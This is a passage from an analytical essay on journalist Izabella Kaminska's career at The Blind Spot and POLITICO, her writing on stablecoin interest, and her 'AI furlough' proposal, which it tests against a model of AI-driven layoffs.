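The due-process argument is the strongest part of her case. Wirecard is a weaker example than she made it sound, because its central fraud was in its accounts. In 2020 the company admitted that €1.9 billion it claimed to have in the bank probably didn't exist, and catching that was mainly a job for auditors. One of her readers objected that due process mostly helps people who can afford a good lawyer. That is true, but people who can't afford one are hardly better off with no hearing.

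Rosenthal, the cryptocurrency critic, shared Kaminska's worry about Canada, but he objected to getting around the rules with untraceable payments and exchanges that don't identify their customers, because these would make large-scale laundering easier. He mentioned Ilya Lichtenstein and Heather Morgan, a New York couple whom American prosecutors had just charged with laundering stolen bitcoin. But Kaminska mostly asked for fair procedures in the article and didn't propose such a workaround. His reply is a stronger argument against her hope that bitcoin could protect people from authoritarian governments.

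She added that she had found little interest in this story on the FT's news pages, although she had first raised the problem about five years earlier. This is one of the few specific examples she gave of the reluctance she had complained about.

### The arrangement with POLITICO

On 31 January 2023, about a year after Kaminska left the FT, POLITICO Europe announced that she was joining as senior finance editor. POLITICO Europe, the European edition of the politics and policy publisher, belongs to the German media group Axel Springer. In *The Blind Spot Plugs Into POLITICO*, Kaminska (2023) explained that she would be based in Britain, run POLITICO's coverage of financial services across Europe, and keep publishing The Blind Spot.

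The deal included a licence to republish articles that POLITICO normally kept for paying customers. Kaminska would choose a few of them for The Blind Spot's premium subscribers and write a weekly newsletter, the Blind Spot Wrap. Anjuli Davies, who had been senior finance correspondent at the Telegraph and covered banking and mergers for Reuters, took over Spot Markets Live and other special projects.

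Kaminska hoped that POLITICO's code of conduct would make The Blind Spot more professional "without losing its unique voice". In return, she thought POLITICO would get something like a Skunk Works, a small team that tests ideas away from the main company. Jamil Anderlini, POLITICO Europe's editor-in-chief, wanted her to help build up POLITICO Pro, the company's paid policy news service, and said he looked forward to launching "more exciting editorial projects" with her.

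A year after arguing that people had to leave large organisations to do anything new, she said that independent media "often lacks in scale, resources and accountability". The two positions are partly compatible. Even at the launch she had admitted that scale mattered and that she didn't have it, and in her diary she often wrote about things a large publisher provides, such as editors, lawyers and a regular salary. Joining POLITICO was still a big compromise, because by her own account journalists are always controlled by whoever pays them, and POLITICO was now paying her and supplying part of what she sold.

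The Blind Spot kept its own voice. In late spring 2024, its home page carried POLITICO's reports on European Central Bank policymakers who had faced criminal charges and on plans to make defence investment more respectable. It also carried The Blind Spot's own *Counter-disinfo tactics are getting more sophisticated ahead of election season* (2024), about fact-checkers touring American newsrooms to "inoculate" journalists against disinformation. That article was much closer to the complaints about consensus with which Kaminska had started the site.

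Her own POLITICO articles included two in 2024 about bank runs, in which customers rush to withdraw their money. A central bank can lend to a bank in trouble, but it wants collateral, meaning assets it can keep if the bank doesn't repay. If it has to value these during the panic, the money may come too late. Banks can avoid this delay by handing over the collateral in advance, which central bankers call pre-positioning. Suppose a bank places loans worth £120 million with the central bank, which examines them and agrees to lend £100 million against them. If customers then start withdrawing their money, the bank can borrow the £100 million at once.

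The first article, "A quiet revolution rocks central banking", came out in January 2024. Youel (2024) discussed it in *A revolution in financial regulation?*, written for the campaign group Positive Money, and hoped the change could also help to deal with shadow banking (lending outside the regulated banks) and make finance greener. *Where Collateral Sleeps*, an academic paper by Gorton, Ross and Ross, cited the article in a footnote to its discussion of Silicon Valley Bank. According to the paper, the bank lost 87 per cent of its deposits in two days in 2023 and couldn't move its collateral to the Federal Reserve quickly enough.

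The second article, "Better collateral pre-positioning regime could have saved Credit Suisse", appeared on POLITICO Pro on 25 April 2024. In it she reported a warning from Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, that without such a regime regulators could be offered yachts and ships as collateral in a crisis. She had already written about how banks were finding new kinds of collateral, in an article that led the host of MacroVoices to first meet her about ten years earlier.

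In September 2025, while Kaminska was still at POLITICO, The Blind Spot (2025) announced a relaunch. It admitted to "overextension" and promised to concentrate on big-picture analysis, which it called "journalistic cartography". According to The Blind Spot, her POLITICO post ended at the end of 2025. Roush reported her departure on 27 January 2026, under a headline that wrongly described her as leaving "to launch" The Blind Spot, which was already four years old. In the article itself, Roush wrote that she left to "focus on" it. Roush gave no reason for her decision, but the relaunch four months earlier suggests that Kaminska was already planning to give the site more time.

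## Full-time at The Blind Spot: stablecoins, AI and jobs

Since leaving POLITICO, Kaminska has concentrated on The Blind Spot and its offshoot The Peg, which covers stablecoins and monetary policy. The newsletter directory Reletter lists only Kaminska and her deputy editor, Dario Garcia Giner, as writers for The Blind Spot.

The main edition comes out daily on Substack, a platform for paid newsletters, alongside the original website. In 2026 many issues were a "linkfest", a summary of the links readers had posted in The Blind Spot's Discord chat over the previous 24 hours. The linkfest began as a trial during a busy stretch of news, and is a modest version of the plan at launch to crowdsource stories from readers.

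AI has already affected what The Blind Spot publishes. In a note to readers in *The Weekly Peg (2/3): Let a thousand stablecoins bloom*, Garcia Giner complained that any teenager could now use AI to produce geopolitical analysis and publish it under a credible-sounding Substack name. That was why The Blind Spot was turning towards colour pieces. But the site has itself published an "AI-assisted summary" of one of its live online discussions.

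Kaminska publishes on Substack "begrudgingly". Kaminska (2025), in *The coming Substack reckoning*, called its model untenable and suggested several replacements. One was "Timeblock Pay", which would let readers buy short periods of access to any title that signed up. Her own website already sells 24 hours for £5, and she suggested about £2.50 for an hour. She thought selling time would work better than selling single articles, because readers can't judge an article before paying for it. Another idea was a guild modelled on the Inns of Court, the societies English barristers belong to. Its members would keep their own income but share lawyers and proofreaders and agree to the same editorial code.

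She had tried to recruit other independent journalists for this sort of thing and found them "like cats". One of Substack's founders showed little interest when she raised it in 2022. Her most ambitious idea was a public news organisation funded by stablecoin profits.

### Who keeps the interest

The Peg began in 2025 as Cash Equivalence. The Blind Spot's *The Weekly Peg (1/3): Singapore hangover* describes Cash Equivalence as a £10-a-month pop-up service on stablecoins and central bank digital currencies. It was renamed The Peg by early November, and by mid-2026 it was a daily newsletter with its own web address. Reletter's *The Peg* lists Kaminska as the newsletter's only writer. According to her biography there, stablecoins are comparable to eurodollars, which are dollar deposits held by banks outside the United States, and need the same close attention.

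Stablecoin issuers earn interest on their customers' money. A customer hands over $1,000 and receives 1,000 tokens. The issuer uses the $1,000 to buy Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the American government. If the bills pay 4 per cent, they earn $40 in a year. When the customer returns the tokens, the issuer pays back the $1,000 and keeps the $40.

In autumn 2025, a headline list in The Blind Spot's *Prepare for the return of certainty and capital intensity* put the reserves of Tether, the largest stablecoin issuer, at about $181 billion, including $135 billion in American government debt. At 4 per cent interest, that debt would earn $5.4 billion a year.

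Economists call the profit from issuing money seigniorage. A central bank earns it on banknotes in much the same way, and normally passes its profits to the government. So when somebody swaps $1,000 in banknotes for stablecoins, about $40 a year goes to a private company rather than the government. If the $1,000 comes from a current account that pays no interest, a bank loses the income instead. This is why Kaminska keeps asking who should receive that income.

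The GENIUS Act, the 2025 US stablecoin law, partly answers her question by forbidding issuers to pay interest to holders. But wallets and exchanges have started offering "rewards" on stablecoin balances, which work much like interest. The Blind Spot's *The Weekly Peg*, in an issue on usury, summarised a warning from the economist Andrew Nigrinis that these rewards could pull trillions of dollars out of bank deposits, and that small banks, and the households and farms that borrow from them, would suffer most.

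Kaminska wants a share of the income to fund a politically independent news organisation for the whole English-speaking world, along the lines of a reformed BBC. A tenth of Tether's interest in the example would bring in $540 million a year. But the money would be unreliable. At an interest rate of 0.1 per cent, the same holdings would earn $135 million, and the newsroom would get $13.5 million. The newsroom would also have an awkward financial stake in the growth of stablecoins, which its reporters would have to cover. She proposes to protect it with legal independence, transparency and scrutiny by readers. These safeguards would probably work better against interfering politicians than against the influence of that stake.

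She is fairly favourable to stablecoins themselves. In the usury issue, she argued that an issuer that holds only safe assets and pays no interest can't feed a credit boom like the one before 2008. She suggested that token holders might later vote to let an issuer make riskier loans, provided they accepted the losses. She gave the example of Bitfinex, a cryptocurrency exchange that hackers robbed in 2016. It spread the loss across its users and gave them a tradable token for each dollar lost. They could later redeem the tokens for cash or swap them for shares in the parent company. Most of those who kept their tokens had their money back by April 2017.

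Gary Gorton, an economist who studies bank runs, argues that money works because people accept it without asking what backs it. Kaminska called this a fair point, but thought that an economy stagnates if the public always has to cover the losses. Her weakest claim was that wide press coverage of Tether's riskier reserves meant its users had knowingly accepted them. In 2021 an American regulator fined Tether $41 million for misleading statements about its reserves, and people can't really consent to a risk that the issuer has misdescribed.

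### What Miran said about AI and layoffs

On 18 February 2026, The Peg interviewed Stephen Miran, a governor of the US Federal Reserve. The Blind Spot's *TRANSCRIPT* lists the questions under The Peg's name, but Kaminska probably asked them, since she is The Peg's only listed writer.

Miran was relaxed about stablecoins. He called them "just wrappers", because owning a Treasury bill is economically much the same as owning a coin whose issuer owns the bill. He was answering a question about coins that pay a return, and he has a point about those. But someone who holds a coin that pays nothing gives up $40 a year compared with holding the bill.

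Michael Barr, another Fed governor, had argued that the AI boom was unlikely to justify lower interest rates, because technological change is structural. The Peg asked Miran whether he agreed. Miran disagreed because he thought AI would push prices down by making things cheaper to produce, which would be a reason to lower rates. He thought it would also raise the neutral rate, the interest rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy, but he had seen no plausible estimate of how much.

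He was less sure whether demand would keep up with the economy's growing capacity. In the 1990s, companies had to hire people to dig up streets and lay telecoms cables, so the new technology created demand as well as supply. Much of the money for AI goes to chip factories in Taiwan, or to a small number of owners of intellectual property who may not spend it.

Miran brought up layoffs himself. Technology has destroyed jobs for thousands of years, he said, and people have always found new ones, so he saw little reason to expect a permanent rise in unemployment. He put the fear down to "a failure of imagination" and gave the example of the social media advertising strategist, a job nobody foresaw in 2000. He said the central bank should help by keeping policy looser while workers moved between industries. The Peg didn't press him on this and went on to stablecoins.

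History is decent evidence that new jobs will appear eventually, but it is much less reassuring about how long they will take or what will happen to people's spending in the meantime. Kaminska took up that problem eight days later.

### AI furlough

Her fullest statement on AI is a Daily Telegraph column of 26 February 2026. That week, technology shares fell after a small firm, Citrini Research, published a scenario written as if by an analyst looking back from the future. In it, companies replace office workers with AI, the workers spend less, and other companies buy more AI as their margins shrink. Citrini called this a loop "with no natural brake". The South African news site Daily Maverick reported that Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal within two days.

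In *The world needs AI-furlough to save middle classes*, Kaminska (2026) thought the danger was real and that markets would not correct it. Machines don't take holidays or pay school fees, so if wages shrink while output grows, companies lose their customers. Companies reward managers for cutting staff, analysts look at the next quarter's earnings, and it is nobody's job to worry about what customers can afford. The gain from cutting staff is also limited, because a company can cut each salary only once. After that, it has to sell more to keep profits growing.

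She was not convinced by a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. She thought it would weaken the link between contribution and reward, and make taxpayers pay for companies' bad investments. She proposed "AI furlough" instead, named after the pandemic schemes in which governments paid idle workers. A company that replaced a worker with AI would have to issue that worker new shares in proportion to their old salary. Existing shareholders would bear the cost, because their stakes would shrink. The worker could live off the dividends or sell the shares to pay for retraining.

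Her opinion piece on The Blind Spot, "Artificial intelligence risks dumb outcomes unless politicians act now", specifies equity equal to a year's salary, while the Telegraph column gives no amount.

Suppose a company worth £500 million replaces 200 people who each earn £40,000. It owes each of them a year's pay in shares, which comes to £8 million, or 1.6 per cent of the company. If the AI costs 30 per cent of their wages, the company saves £5.6 million a year, enough to cover the shares in about 17 months. This supports her claim that the cost would be small for a healthy company. But the payment also adds little to demand. At a dividend yield of 3 per cent, £40,000 of shares pays £1,200 a year. A worker who sells the shares gets a year's pay, which is generous for a redundancy settlement but doesn't replace the earnings from a career.

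Like the Bitfinex rescue, the plan gives people who suffer a loss a stake in the business that imposed it. The drawback in both cases is that they depend on that business surviving. Kaminska accepts this and cites it as a reason the scheme would still let weak companies fail.

Deciding who qualifies would be harder. She wanted the test to be whether AI had replaced a person's work, not whether they were formally an employee. Companies would then have a strong incentive to describe their layoffs as something else. The public sector has no shares to give, so she suggested that support there might depend on improvements in the service and on how long a person had worked in it.

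Kaminska's worry in the column is greatest if AI is good enough to replace large numbers of people, and she doesn't argue that it does the work badly. She doubts that enough people will be able to buy what companies produce if each company cuts its own payroll. She questions the investment only to the extent that it destroys its own market. The law she wants would apply to employers, not to the developers of AI models. It is also a practical answer to the question she asked in 2012 about who owns the robots.

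### The layoff trap

Four days after her column, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) put a similar argument into a mathematical model in *The AI Layoff Trap*. In the model, identical companies sell to a market that includes one another's workers. Suppose a worker costs £100 a year and AI can do the job for £30, so replacing the worker saves £70. The worker recovers 30 per cent of the lost income from other sources and spends half of any income on the industry's products. The industry therefore loses £35 in sales. If ten companies share the market equally, each loses £3.50. The company that replaced the worker is £66.50 better off, while its nine rivals lose £31.50 in total.

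Replacing workers also gets harder as a company moves on to more difficult jobs. If s is the saving per job, ℓ the lost sales, N the number of companies and k the rate at which the difficulty grows, each company automates a share of its jobs equal to (s − ℓ/N)/k. They would all earn the most if they stopped at (s − ℓ)/k. If the extra cost of fitting in the AI rises from nothing for the easiest job to £100 for the hardest, each company replaces 66.5 per cent of its workers, although their joint profits would be highest at 35 per cent.

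The model supports Kaminska's main point that companies can hurt themselves collectively by replacing workers who are also their customers. But she blames short-term thinking, whereas the companies in the model foresee the consequences. They automate anyway because a company that holds back still loses sales when its rivals cut staff, and it misses out on the savings. Her warning that a company will put itself out of business by eroding its customers' incomes is therefore true of an industry as a whole, but much less so of any single company.

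Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also tested worker equity and found that it narrows the gap but doesn't close it. With the numbers above, giving workers all the profits would reduce automation only from 66.5 to 63.6 per cent. No company would share its profits voluntarily, because it would bear the whole cost while its rivals got most of the extra spending. This helps Kaminska's case for a law.

But unlike ordinary profit-sharing, her scheme would make a company owe shares only when it replaced somebody. The shares would therefore act more like the severance pay in the model, which makes each replacement less profitable. A year's salary spread over ten years adds £10 a year to the cost of replacing the £100 worker, and automation falls to 57 per cent. Getting it down to 35 per cent would take about £33 a year, or more than three years' salary over the decade. Kaminska's proposal would help, but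 on these figures it is much too small.

The only complete remedy in the model is a tax on each automated job equal to the sales that rivals lose, which is £31.50 in this example. The government could spend the proceeds on retraining. In the model, a basic income would raise living standards but not change the incentive to automate, which is a better reason for Kaminska to doubt the policy than those in her column.

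### Lower prices and new jobs

The best reply to this is that the savings don't disappear. If competition makes the company pass on the £70 it saves, its customers have £70 more to spend on other things, and the AI supplier has the remaining £30. The worker has lost £100, but total spending need not fall. In a survey of the debate by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, the optimists expect such gains to increase demand for work that people do best. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) argues that automation could benefit workers through its effect on prices, but only if AI vastly outperforms them.

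Kaminska doesn't address this reply in her column, which is the biggest gap in her argument. Cheaper goods are little comfort to somebody who has just lost a salary, but that is a point about fairness, and her argument was about total demand. For demand to fall, the savings have to go to people who don't spend them, which was also Miran's worry about the owners of intellectual property.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas build that assumption into their basic model, in which company owners spend nothing on the industry's products. When they relax it, the excess automation shrinks. They also admit that their measure of welfare counts money, so it understates how much more people can buy when prices fall. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, companies would instead automate too little. They think this unlikely for now, because workers displaced in earlier waves suffered large and lasting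 falls in earnings.

Much therefore depends on how quickly people find work again. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) suggests that even quick re-employment may not be enough. In its simulation of a job market where AI costs 70 per cent of a human wage, 94 per cent of dismissed workers eventually find another job, and companies expand from 250 positions to 312. Unemployment still rises by 4.1 percentage points because AI competes for the vacancies too.

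Human employment falls by about 12 people in total. When the simulation bans dismissals, employment still falls by 5, as companies give new positions to AI. Kaminska's plan would not cover the people who would otherwise have been hired, because a company owes no shares to somebody it never hired. The plan might also increase their number, since a company could avoid issuing shares by waiting for staff to leave and then filling their jobs with AI.
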